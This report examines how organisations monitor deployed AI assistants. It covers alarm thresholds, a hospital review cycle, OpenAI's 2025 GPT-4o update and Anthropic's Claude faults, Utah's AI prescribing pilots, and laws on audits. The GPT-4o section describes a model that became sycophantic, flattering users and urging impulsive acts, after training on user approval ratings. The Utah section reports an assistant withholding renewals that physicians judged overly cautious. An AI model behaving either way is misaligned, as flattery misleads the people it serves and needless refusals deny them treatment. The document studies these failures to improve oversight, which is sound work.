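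But a fixed set of cases cannot show that the users have changed, and synthetic cases may be too tidy. In *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians*, Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026) asked clinicians to guess whether transcripts of medical visits were real. The clinicians recognised 86% of the synthetic transcripts, partly because nobody in them interrupted or changed the subject. A small deployer could use synthetic cases to check known changes and pool real cases with similar organisations to look for other changes.

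### Testing on a schedule or after a change

Workshop participants whose views Rao and colleagues collected for NIST had not settled whether to test on a schedule or in response to events. A test triggered by a new model, prompt or document store can find damage before users encounter it, while a scheduled test can find changes in users or in the world, which nobody announces.

Shah and colleagues describe triggered tests of Hyperscribe, an assistant from Canvas Medical that turns recorded visits into entries in a patient's chart. They tested seven versions on the same 823 cases. Three rounds of changes to prompts and structure left the median score at about 84%, and then newer models raised it to 95%. Each version cost about $3,600 to test, but clinicians had first spent 919 hours on the grading criteria. A company that has already built such a test can therefore check another version cheaply,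 but many clinics without one can't afford to do the same.

A deployer can run a test triggered by an event, such as a model update, only if it knows the event has happened. Providers sometimes change a model without telling customers, but *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) shows that outsiders can detect some of these changes using few tokens.

Most high-stakes deployers will need both kinds of test. The clinical example in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) combines weekly or monthly reviews with extra ones after incidents, sudden shifts in performance or software updates. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) recommends resetting alarm thresholds at regular intervals and after major changes. A deployer that does this should still keep the original baseline, because replacing it after every update could hide a series of small declines.

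### Where to set the alarm

A lower threshold detects real problems sooner but wastes more reviews on false alarms. For the earlier CUSUM, with 400 graded answers a week, the averages are roughly these:

| Alarm when the total exceeds | Time between false alarms | Time to detect a rise from 2% to 3% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 58 weeks | 3.5 weeks |
| 10 | 11 years | 6 weeks |

If the assistant gives 10,000 answers a week, a one-point rise in the error rate causes 100 extra wrong answers a week. The lower threshold would prevent about 250 wrong answers each time this happened, but would add slightly less than one false alarm a year. That is clearly worthwhile if the errors are missed emergencies and a review takes two days, but it may not be if the errors are clumsy summaries that staff correct anyway. The software company SAS lists this kind of cost comparison, called economic design, as one of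 the three main ways to set up a CUSUM.

The choice also depends on what the deployer will do after an alarm. Xie lists possible responses ranging from recalibration and human review to suspending a feature. A deployer could use the lower threshold to trigger an inexpensive check, such as grading another 400 recent answers, and suspend the assistant only if the new sample confirms the rise or the total passes the higher threshold.

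## How organisations check assistants in use

Organisations check assistants in a repeating cycle. They log conversations, grade a sample and compare the error rate with a baseline. If the rate has risen, they find the cause, correct it and test again to confirm that the errors have stopped.

### One full cycle

Suppose a hospital's assistant drafts replies to patients' messages, and clinicians edit the drafts before sending them. For each message, the hospital logs the patient's words, the draft and the clinician's final reply. It also logs the model version, the system prompt and the documents that the assistant found, because staff need those details to work out later which change came just before any errors.

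Each week the hospital draws 400 conversations at random, and two clinicians grade the drafts against a written standard. The baseline error rate is 2%, or eight errors a week. This week they find 20, far more than chance would normally produce.

An investigator sorts the errors by date, department, language and type. Of the 20 errors, 13 concern drug doses, and all 13 came after Tuesday, when the IT department replaced the assistant's document store. The investigator reruns those 13 messages several times with each store, old and new, changing nothing else. The errors keep appearing with the new store and almost disappear with the old one, so the new store is probably the cause.

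The hospital can now repair the new store or go back to the old one. Going back is usually faster if someone kept the old version, but it also brings back whatever problem the change was meant to solve. The hospital also has to look for other affected patients. If the assistant drafts 10,000 replies a week, thirteen dose errors in a sample of 400 imply about 325 a week, and clinicians may not have corrected them all.

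A repair can break answers that used to be right, so the hospital reruns the thirteen failures along with cases that the assistant previously handled well, and grades a new random sample the following week.

### OpenAI's GPT-4o update

This cycle depends on grading the right thing. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT, after tests that mostly looked good. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

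OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. In one stage of training, the model writes responses, OpenAI scores them with several reward signals, and high-scoring responses become more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which sometimes favour agreeable answers. It also changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI initially assessed that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

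OpenAI then checked the new model in four ways:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Offline evaluations, which are fixed tests of skills such as maths, coding and chat | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations, aimed mostly at malicious users but also covering topics such as suicide and health | No test specifically tracked sycophancy |
| Hands-on sessions with in-house experts | Some testers said the behaviour "felt" slightly off |
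| A/B test, which gives the new version to a small number of users and compares their ratings and usage | Users seemed to like it |

OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on the model, but their work was not yet part of the release process. The expert testers did not name sycophancy either, and some were more worried about a change in tone and style. OpenAI had to choose between the testers' impressions and the favourable numbers, and released the update.

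The A/B test was poorly suited to catching problems caused by the training, because both relied partly on users' approval. If people enjoy flattery, a flattering model will score well in both. The expert testers applied a different standard, but a vague feeling is hard to act on, and a company that stopped a release whenever testers had one would release very little. A reasonable response would have been a quick, targeted test, such as writing a hundred messages in which a user proposes a bad plan and comparing the old and new models' replies.

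OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it on Friday. It watched early usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it could see that the model was misbehaving. Late that night it changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The fault lasted about five days. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

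OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and let behaviour problems block a release, even when the evidence is qualitative and the A/B test looks good. Previously, it had mostly used its tests for hallucination and deception to track progress, and they had not directly blocked launches. The company also planned to let volunteers try some models early. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected subtle effects, but it promised to announce even small updates in future and list their known limitations. OpenAI made these promises within days of the rollback, so its account has no evidence of how well the changes work.

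### Anthropic's faults in 2025 and 2026

An assistant can get worse even when its model has not been retrained. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three faults in the software that ran its Claude models in August and September 2025.

The first fault sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs, where the answers were worse. It began on 5 August and affected about 0.8% of requests. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers sent more requests to the wrong servers, up to 16% in the worst hour. Follow-up messages usually went to the same server as the first, so some people got poor answers repeatedly while others noticed nothing.

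The second fault occasionally gave high probability to words or characters that should have been unlikely, so Thai or Chinese characters could appear in an English answer. The third sometimes removed the most probable word from consideration when the model was picking the next word. A workaround had hidden this fault since December 2024. Engineers removed the workaround in August because they believed they had fixed the underlying cause.

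Anthropic's evaluations did not detect the decline that users were reporting. One reason was that Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Another was that errors in a small share of requests barely change the overall error rate. If requests sent to the wrong servers had an error rate 20 percentage points higher than normal, then with 0.8% of requests affected, the overall rate would rise by only 0.16 points. Even if test questions were routed in the same way as real traffic, a test of 1,000 questions would contain only about eight affected requests and one or two extra errors.

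Users began complaining in early August, but at first these complaints looked like normal variation in feedback. Anthropic opened an investigation in late August. After correcting the third fault in one model on 4 September, it noticed similar complaints about another, Opus 3, and rolled back the change there on 12 September. Anthropic's public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), marks the case as resolved on 17 September. The company developed more sensitive evaluations and said it would run them continuously on the systems that serve real users.

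The faults' effect on customers also depended on where they bought access. The share of Sonnet 4 requests sent to the wrong servers peaked at 0.18% on Amazon's cloud service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's. A deployer should therefore log which service supplied each answer, as well as the model's name.

The faults that Anthropic reported in 2026 were in the product around the model. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints about its programming assistant, Claude Code, to three changes in March and April:

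- On 4 March, Anthropic reduced the default amount of reasoning to make the assistant faster. Its tests had correctly shown a slight loss of quality, but the company misjudged how much users would mind.
- On 26 March, it released a change that was supposed to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned after more than an hour. A bug made the deletion happen at every later turn, so the assistant lost track of why it had made earlier choices.
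- On 16 April, it added an instruction to keep answers short. Several weeks of testing had shown no decline. A broader set of tests, run while engineers removed lines of the system prompt one at a time, later found a drop of 3% on one evaluation.

The bug in the second change got past human reviewers, automated code review, several kinds of software test and Anthropic's own staff, who used the product every day. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. Anthropic later gave the faulty code to two of its models for review, along with the related code they needed to understand it. Opus 4.7 found the bug, but the older Opus 4.6 did not.

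None of the three changes affected the API, so an outside auditor who tested Claude only through the API would have missed them all. Anthropic said that more of its staff would use the same version as customers, and that it would run a broad set of tests on each model whenever it changed Claude Code's system prompt. It also plans a more gradual release for changes that might reduce quality.

The time from each change to its correction varied widely:

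| Fault | Began | Corrected | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o sycophancy | 24 April 2025 | 28–29 April | About 5 days |
| Claude requests sent to wrong servers | 5 August 2025 | 4–16 September | 30–42 days |
| Claude stray characters | 25 August 2025 | 2 September | 8 days |
| Claude word-picking fault | 26 August 2025 | 4–12 September | 9–17 days |
| Claude Code reduced reasoning | 4 March 2026 | 7 April | 34 days |
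| Claude Code lost reasoning | 26 March 2026 | 10 April | 15 days |
| Claude Code short answers | 16 April 2026 | 20 April | 4 days |

The last fault was short-lived partly because Anthropic was already investigating other complaints when it introduced the change. In most of these cases, recognising the problem took longer than correcting it, and users' reports were essential. Organisations that deploy assistants in high-stakes settings can't count on such reports. A programmer often finds out within minutes that code doesn't work, but a patient may never learn that an assistant's advice was slightly worse than it would have been a month earlier.

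### Utah's prescription pilots

A deployer can have professionals check individual decisions, while a provider with hundreds of millions of users can check only a tiny share. Utah has made such checks a condition of two experiments in which AI prescribes medicine. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily relax state rules for a company that wants to try a new use of AI. Before doing so, it consults outside reviewers with clinical and technical experience, according to its *Regulatory Relief Process*. The applicant must also supply a working version that the office can test and try to break.

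The first experiment began in January 2026 with Doctronic, a company whose assistant renews existing prescriptions for about 190 common drugs. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports results from the first five months, when a physician still had to authorise every renewal. The assistant recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first physician to review those recommendations agreed with 91% of them. In the other 28% of cases the assistant did not recommend renewal. Physicians agreed with 69% of those decisions and called the remaining 31% overly cautious. For every 1,000 requests, that works out as follows:

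| | First physician agreed | First physician did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant recommended renewal | 655 | 65 | 720 |
| Assistant did not recommend renewal | 193 | 87 | 280 |

The assistant and the first physician therefore agreed on about 85% of all requests. When the first physician wanted more information before approving a renewal, a second physician reviewed the case. Doctronic reports that at least one of the two approved 97% of recommended renewals. But the second physician saw only cases the first had questioned, so the extra review could not lower the agreement rate, only raise it. Also sending a second physician a random sample of approved renewals would show how often the first had approved too readily.

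The physicians worked for Doctronic and judged each renewal using the information the assistant had gathered. If the assistant failed to ask about a relevant illness, the physician might not have known that anything was missing. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considered whether the pilot should require access to patients' existing health records. The office has also begun an independent review of the results.

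Agreement rates do not distinguish trivial disagreements from dangerous ones, so Doctronic also rated the risk in cases where its assistant and the physicians differed. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status page written about three months into the pilot, says that none of the reported cases exceeded "minor-to-moderate risk". The office had received no reports of serious safety incidents. Outside testers who tried to misuse the assistant found potential weaknesses, but the office judged that the safeguards greatly reduced the risk to typical users. The office did not yet have robust evidence that the pilot benefited patients, because it had scheduled most measurements of benefit for later phases.

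Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune the assistant to approve more renewals in response to the overly cautious decisions. That could help patients who would otherwise go without medicine, but it could also lead to more unsafe renewals. Noora Health faced the same trade-off in reverse when it revised its triage rules. Doctronic would need to measure both kinds of error again after any such change, and Canvas Medical's practice of testing each version of Hyperscribe on the same cases is a good model.

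The pilot has also met opposition. In a letter of 20 April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards and called for the pilot's immediate suspension. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that it looked forward to involving the board more in vetting and oversight, and the two have since formed a joint working group. Bressman (2026), in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah*, calls the state's approach "a flawed regulatory playbook". TechTarget reports that Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and law at Stanford, finds the contract unclear about Doctronic's accountability if the assistant's errors injure patients.

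Physicians will check the assistant's decisions less often as Utah's prescription renewal pilot proceeds. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* describes a plan to review the first 250 patients' cases before renewal and the next 1,000 after renewal. Fierce Healthcare later reported that the second phase will check 10% of cases, which would leave most of the assistant's first unsupervised decisions unreviewed.

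The second experiment goes further, since it allows AI to issue new prescriptions. Nolla Health, a New York company, announced it in October 2026. As ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) explains, adults with acne fill in a questionnaire and scan their faces with a phone, and the assistant produces a treatment plan and, if appropriate, a prescription. Physicians' involvement falls in three stages:

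1. For the first 100 patients, two physicians independently review every prescription, and both must approve it before it reaches the patient. This stage lasts at least four weeks.
2. Up to the 500th patient, the assistant issues prescriptions directly, and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly. This stage lasts at least eight weeks.
3. After that, a physician reviews a 10% sample each month, plus every case that involves a side effect or that the assistant has passed to a human.

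To move to the next stage, Nolla needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval. A hundred patients are too few to test the first condition well. If the state counts one prescription per patient, an assistant with a true agreement rate of 92% would still have about an 18% chance of reaching the target. Seeing no serious adverse events in 100 patients is also limited evidence of safety, because by the rule of three the true rate could be as high as 3%. With 500 patients, it could be as high as 0.6%. These limits are easier to accept for acne treatment, which Nolla describes as low-risk, than they would be for heart medicine.

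The first stage would also miss patients who needed treatment but didn't get a prescription if, as ABC News describes it, physicians review the prescriptions that the assistant generates. The third stage sensibly combines a random sample with a full review of the cases most likely to involve harm. But a wrong prescription that causes no reported side effect would have only about a one-in-ten chance of reaching a physician.

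Utah's twelve-month agreement with Nolla's parent company, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), makes the company responsible for monitoring. It also forbids the company to disclaim liability in its terms of service for harm caused by the assistant's outputs, which at least partly addresses the kind of concern Mello raised about Doctronic.

### Obstacles that practitioners reported to NIST

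Utah's pilots have physicians to grade decisions and a regulator to receive the results, but many organisations have neither. To identify the obstacles they face, Rao and colleagues held three online workshops for NIST in April and May 2025 with federal specialists and about 200 outside experts. The team also reviewed 87 papers, and two reviewers sorted the statements from the workshops and papers by theme. The team listed the obstacles but did not estimate how common each one is or how much harm it causes.

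Organisations can face obstacles before they grade any answers. Their logs may be scattered across several systems, and they have no logs of what employees do with AI through personal accounts. Suppliers may not reveal how their software uses a model's inputs and outputs. Feedback forms are a poor substitute for logs because most people ignore them and dissatisfied users are more likely to respond.

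Grading is difficult without ground truth. Participants also complained that there were no agreed standards for monitoring, and one said it was "often unclear what exactly to monitor and how". Others asked whether organisations had set a baseline, and how large a deviation should trigger a review. A shared standard could settle some of these questions, but the acceptable error rate would still depend on the use.

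Even when monitoring reveals a problem, it may be unclear who should act. A hospital can rewrite the instructions it gives the assistant, but it can't repair a fault in the provider's servers. A contract that names a contact at the provider and sets a deadline for a response would help, as would an agreed way to switch the assistant off while the two sides investigate.

Cost discourages monitoring at every stage. Organisations need computing power and experts who can judge the answers, and participants said these experts were hard to hire and train. One said that suppliers had no incentive to build monitoring until customers wanted it. Another complained that an organisation could take months to approve a field study, even one exempt from the usual rules on research with human subjects.

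Companies also have little incentive to publish their failures, because disclosure can expose them to lawsuits or reveal trade secrets. OpenAI and Anthropic published detailed accounts of faults that users had already noticed. A company faces less pressure to disclose a fault that nobody outside has seen, so published accounts probably overrepresent faults that outsiders can see. Existing incident databases also use different criteria for what to include.

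Workshop participants talked more than the papers did about how people interact with AI, and less about security. Rao and colleagues suggest that researchers have not studied this interaction enough. That gap matters in high-stakes use, where organisations often rely on a nurse or official to catch an assistant's errors.

### Privacy and conversation logs

Conversations with a hospital's assistant may include diagnoses, and those with a lender's may include debts and family problems. A leak could harm even people whom the assistant served well. People who expect strangers to read their messages may also leave out facts that the assistant needs. Removing names does not fully solve the problem. Rao and colleagues cite research showing that timestamps and details of someone's activity can help others identify them. Software that looks for personal information can also miss sensitive passages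 that contain no name or address.

Strict privacy rules can delay the discovery of faults. During the 2025 incidents, Anthropic's privacy controls limited engineers' access to conversations, especially those that users had not submitted as feedback. The company says this prevented engineers from examining the interactions they needed to identify or reproduce the bugs.

One way to protect users' privacy is to report only patterns across many conversations. Anthropic's monitoring tool Clio does this, and its developers acknowledge a trade-off between privacy and detail. Such a tool might show that questions about drug doses had doubled, but an expert would still need to read the answers to grade them.

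Another option is to keep the logs inside the organisation that already holds the data. A hospital can let its own clinicians grade a sample of the logs under the same access rules as medical records. This protects patients' privacy better than sending the logs elsewhere, but it means the organisation is grading itself.

Utah's agreement with Nolla bars the company from selling or otherwise transferring user data, with a few exceptions. One exception lets state-approved auditors receive individual records once identifying details have been removed, but those details may be necessary for the audit. An auditor checking a dose may need the patient's age, weight and kidney function, and one checking for bias needs to know the patient's group. Each added detail makes the patient easier to identify.

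Testers can avoid using users' data by running synthetic cases through the live system, and Anthropic's plan for continuous evaluation could work this way. With enough cases, such tests could catch a fault like the one that sent requests to the wrong servers. They are less likely to reveal a problem that nobody thought to test for.

For most high-stakes deployers, the best compromise is probably to use synthetic cases for routine checks and let a small group of authorised experts read a random sample of real conversations. Outside auditors could receive de-identified cases from that sample and examine the full records on the deployer's premises when they need more detail. The deployer should also delete logs after a fixed period, but one long enough for errors to come to light. If a missed diagnosis typically comes to light after two months, a hospital that deletes its logs after 30 days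 won't be able to check what the assistant told the patient.

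## What laws require once a system is in use

Utah could set conditions for its prescription pilots because it was relaxing other rules in return. Elsewhere, a deployer's legal duty to check an assistant depends on the place and the use. The table shows these duties as of December 2026. The last column covers the case where the assistant's underlying model is replaced the day after the required check is completed.

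| Rule | Check required | Status | Does the new model trigger a new check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, hiring tools | Bias audit every year | In force since July 2023 | No |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Assessment before release, then continuous monitoring | Applies to hiring and credit from 2 December 2027 | Only if it is a "substantial modification" |
| US federal agencies, high-impact AI | Testing before use, then ongoing monitoring | In force; agencies had until 3 April 2026 to comply | Yes, if the modification is significant |
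| US medical software | Review before sale, and tests of later changes | In force | Tests, yes; a new review, only in some cases |
| US banks, model risk | Validation and monitoring, as advice only | Revised in April 2026; excludes generative AI | No |
| California, AI auditors | None; the laws set standards for auditors | Signed in September 2026 | No |

### New York City's yearly audit

Under New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021*, an employer may screen candidates with an automated tool only if an independent auditor has audited it for bias within the past year and a summary of the results is public. If the tool selects candidates, the auditor calculates the selection rate for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two, and then the impact ratios. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool.

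If the tool gives scores, the auditor instead calculates the share of each group that scored above the median. Few employers use the median as their cutoff, so the required calculation can miss differences in who gets interviewed. Suppose 800 people from group A and 200 from group B apply, and half of each group scores above the median. The impact ratio is 1. But if the employer interviews only the top 50, 46 from A and four from B, the interview rates are 5.75% and 2%, a ratio of 0.35.

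Auditors may also merge data from different jobs and even different employers, which can hide a gap. In this example, more of group B's applicants want the job that is easier to get:

| | Group A advances | Group B advances | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse job | 120 of 200 (60%) | 126 of 300 (42%) | 0.70 |
| Office job | 60 of 300 (20%) | 28 of 200 (14%) | 0.70 |
| Both jobs merged | 180 of 500 (36%) | 154 of 500 (31%) | 0.86 |

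The ratio for each job is below the four-fifths threshold, but the merged ratio is above it. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) notes that the city's guidance does not distinguish between per-job and merged ratios, and that its worked example appears to use a merged one.

Few employers have published audits. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 and the required notices to applicants from 13. In *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies.

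These figures do not show how many employers broke the law, because the law covers a tool only if it "substantially assists or replaces" human discretion. Under the city's rules, a tool does this if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a human judgement. An employer that treats an assistant's ranking as one factor among several can conclude that it needs no audit, and outsiders can't see how much weight the ranking gets.

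The city has done little to test such conclusions. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises a review by the New York State Comptroller, who examined enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective". The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had found one problem in 32 published audits, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. When the staff phoned the city's 311 hotline with questions about hiring tools, 75% of their calls never reached the department.

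The department accepted most of the comptroller's recommendations. It can seek penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day. In November 2026, WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* advised companies to expect more aggressive enforcement from the department, which has a new commissioner and more money and staff.

Even strict enforcement would not catch a model swap. New York City's *NYC Rules Amendment for Automated Employment Decisionmaking Tools* bars the use of a tool more than a year after its last audit, but it does not require a new audit when the tool changes. An employer could complete an audit on 1 March, change the model on 2 March and rely on the old results for almost a year. A rejected applicant might argue that a new model makes a new, unaudited tool, but would first have to learn of the change. Gerchick's team found that, without version numbers, it was hard to tell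 whether a tool had changed substantially between its 2023 and 2024 audits.

Repeating the audit each year may not produce new evidence either. The team found 2024 successors to 13 of the 25 audit reports from 2023, and some of these appeared to use data from the same period as the originals.

### Continuous monitoring under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act's list of high-risk uses includes hiring, credit scoring, decisions about public benefits and emergency triage of patients. Providers of such systems will have to assess them before release, then follow a written plan for collecting and analysing performance data for as long as the systems are in use. Deployers will have to monitor them too. Providers will also have to report serious incidents to the authorities, in most cases within 15 days of learning about them.

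These duties don't apply yet. The EU postponed them in Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which came into force on 27 July 2026, as Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* explains. The date for the listed uses moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a guide from the Slovenian regulator AKOS. AI built into regulated products such as medical devices gets a 12-month extension, to August 2028.

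Once the rules apply, replacing a system's model will require a new assessment only if the change is a "substantial modification", meaning one that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. A provider that described the replacement in advance, and showed how it would keep the system within the rules, could therefore go ahead without a new assessment. In hiring and credit, the provider carries out the assessment itself, so even a new one need not involve an outsider. The monitoring plan matters more here, because it continues whether or not anyone classes the change as substantial.

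Systems already in use when the rules take effect are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, although those used by public authorities have a separate deadline. Adding a new model to an exempt system could make the whole law apply to it for the first time, so a deployer might put off a useful upgrade to avoid the extra work.

### US federal agencies

The US government's rules for its own AI come closest to requiring a new check when a model is replaced. The Office of Management and Budget's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (memorandum M-25-21, 2025) covers "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on people's rights, safety or access to services. Agencies must test such a system before using it. If they can't see the underlying model, they must test it from outside, for instance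 by sending it questions and observing the answers.

An agency must also write an impact assessment that schedules reassessments and specifies what reassessment will follow a significant modification. It must design its monitoring to detect changes to the system after deployment, which matters when a provider replaces a model without announcing it. But the agency decides which modifications are significant, and the required independent reviewer works for the same agency.

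The memorandum gave agencies until 3 April 2026 to comply or stop using the system. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* describes what happened when its reporters contacted 28 agencies:

- The Department of Veterans Affairs filled in the compliance fields for 90 high-impact uses, including help with reviewing colonoscopy results, and moved four others out of deployment.
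- NASA said that its one high-impact use had proper safeguards, but its own inventory listed the monitoring protocols as unfinished.
- The Department of Energy reclassified two uses, both involving Microsoft's Copilot assistants, as not high-impact, which exempted them.
- The departments of Justice, Homeland Security, and Health and Human Services were among those that neither replied nor posted an updated inventory.

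Reclassification can be legitimate. For example, an office assistant that drafts emails is not a principal basis for anyone's benefits decision. But as in New York, the organisation that would have to check the system also decides whether the duty applies. Agencies can also exempt small, short pilots or waive individual requirements. The memorandum does not give the public a right to enforce it.

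### Medical software and plans for later changes

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical devices before companies can sell them, and software can count as a device. If a company later makes a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, it normally needs another review. This works poorly for AI software because its makers may want to update it several times a year.

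In 2022, Congress let the FDA approve some changes to a device in advance, through a predetermined change control plan. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, the tests each must pass, and the likely benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission, provided it follows the plan and the tests succeed.

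This arrangement ties the check to the change. A manufacturer that retrains its own image-reading model on more scans can specify the test cases and the minimum accuracy beforehand. Replacing one company's general language model with another's would be harder to plan for, because the manufacturer may know little about the new model until its release. A swap outside the plan would need a new FDA review if it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness.

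Many hospital assistants never go through this process. US law does not count some software that advises clinicians as a medical device, provided the clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations. An assistant that drafts notes, or that suggests a diagnosis and gives its reasons, may therefore need no FDA review, either initially or after a change.

### Banks and California's auditors

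Banks have managed "model risk", the danger of losses or bad decisions from faulty quantitative models, since long before chatbots. In April 2026, federal regulators replaced their main guidance on the subject, which dated from 2011. The new guidance covers validation, monitoring and products bought from suppliers, according to *Model Risk Management* (2026), the announcement from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC). It excludes generative AI as "novel and rapidly evolving", and regulators will not criticise a bank for not following the guidance.

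A bank could therefore have detailed advice for a conventional credit-scoring formula and none for a language model that reads loan applications. Sullivan & Cromwell, a law firm, notes that generative AI still falls under regulators' general expectations about managing risk. The regulators also plan to ask for comments on banks' use of it. For now, replacing one model with another would not trigger anything in the guidance.

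California has instead regulated the auditors, through two bills that Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2026, as summarised by CIO Dive. Assembly Bill 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. Senate Bill 813 sets out how third-party organisations can assess AI systems. A California State Assembly committee analysis called these organisations "effectively super-auditors", able to judge whether a system exceeds the legal minimum. AI safety groups supported Senate Bill 813, and technology trade associations opposed it.

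These laws could make audits more trustworthy, but they do not require an employer or hospital to commission an audit or to repeat one after the system changes. Another law or a contract would have to impose that duty.

The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection law, also made a proposal in 2026 about political bias in chatbots. Because it is only a proposal, it does not yet require anyone to test for this bias. New York's audit covers only sex, race and ethnicity, so it does not measure political bias either.

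### Liability without an audit law

An organisation can be liable for discrimination even where no law requires an audit. Illinois, for example, has banned the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions since January 2026 and requires employers to give notice that they use AI in those decisions (Cunningham and Witt, 2026).

The leading US lawsuit is *Mobley v. Workday*, which began in 2023. Workday sells software that employers use to screen applicants, and the plaintiffs allege that it discriminated by race, age and disability. Workday did not employ them, so the court had to decide whether they could sue it. According to Akin's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026), the court rejected the argument that Workday was an employment agency, because nothing showed that it recruited candidates. But the court accepted that Workday could be an "agent"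 of its customers, because they had plausibly delegated to it their traditional job of rejecting and advancing candidates.

On 22 June 2026, Judge Rita Lin allowed claims under California's employment discrimination law to proceed but granted other parts of Workday's motion to dismiss. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that the plaintiffs had adequately alleged a link to California by claiming that Workday designs and runs its screening tools there. Miller (2026) reports in *Workday must face nationwide discrimination claims over AI tools* that the allegations cover job seekers across the country. In July, the court refused to allow an early appeal of a ruling that applicants can bring disparate-impact claims under federal age discrimination law.

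These rulings settle only which claims can go forward, not whether Workday's tools discriminated, but they still give suppliers a reason to test. Liability depends on what happened to the applicants, whichever model rejected them, so an audit of last year's model would be weak evidence about this year's rejections. California's employment regulations explicitly treat anti-bias testing as relevant to a claim or defence, and list how recent it is among the factors that matter.

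However, a lawsuit is a slow substitute for monitoring. Three years into the Workday case, the parties were still arguing about which claims could proceed.

### Whether audits give false assurance

An audit can do harm if it persuades people to trust a tool that nobody has properly tested. The best evidence comes from Gerchick and colleagues, who analysed 116 New York audits published between July 2023 and November 2024. New York's rules allow auditors to use invented "test data" when there is too little real data, and 16% of the reports used it. In at least one, the auditor had produced applicants' scores with a random-number generator, so the results could not show how the tool treats people.

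Missing information was a more common problem, with some applicants' race or sex unknown in 83% of the audits. The employer whose assistant advances 30% of group A and 23% of group B (46 of 200 applicants) might have another 100 applicants who did not state their group. If all 100 belonged to B, the group's true rate could be anywhere from 15% (46 of 300) to 49% (146 of 300), depending on how many of them advanced, and its impact ratio could be from 0.51 to 1.62.

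By this method, 70% of the ratios in the audits could have been below 0.8. The researchers acknowledge that the missing applicants are unlikely to all come from one group. When they assumed that these applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones, the share fell to 28%, which is still large.

Some auditors and suppliers nevertheless made sweeping claims. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even where demographic data was missing for the vast majority of applicants, and the researchers found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool. A supplier wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", which no set of impact ratios could establish.

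This is strong evidence that the published audits could mislead readers, but the team did not measure how many employers or applicants the audits misled. Some of the researchers work for the American Civil Liberties Union, which has campaigned for stronger audits, though the team published its data and code so others can check the results. *Auditing Work* (2024), based on interviews with 16 experts and practitioners, also concluded that the law had failed to create an effective auditing regime.

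People who conduct these audits accept much of the criticism but blame the rules for specifying too little. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) shows that New York's rules leave much to the auditor, including how to get access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), whose authors have published audits under the New York law, proposes checking each tool against written criteria. Before calculating any ratios, the auditor would check how the organisation governs the tool and whether it has assessed the risks. The authors sell the kind of audit they want to strengthen, but they concede that mathematical measures alone cannot capture or prevent discrimination.

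Another argument for the law is that it makes audit results public. In 53% of the audits that Gerchick's team studied, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. Without a duty to publish, applicants and researchers would probably never have seen those figures. The team wants to keep the audits and improve them. It recommends that employers file each audit with the regulator before using a tool, keep old audits online, and record the tool's version number and the dates of the data.

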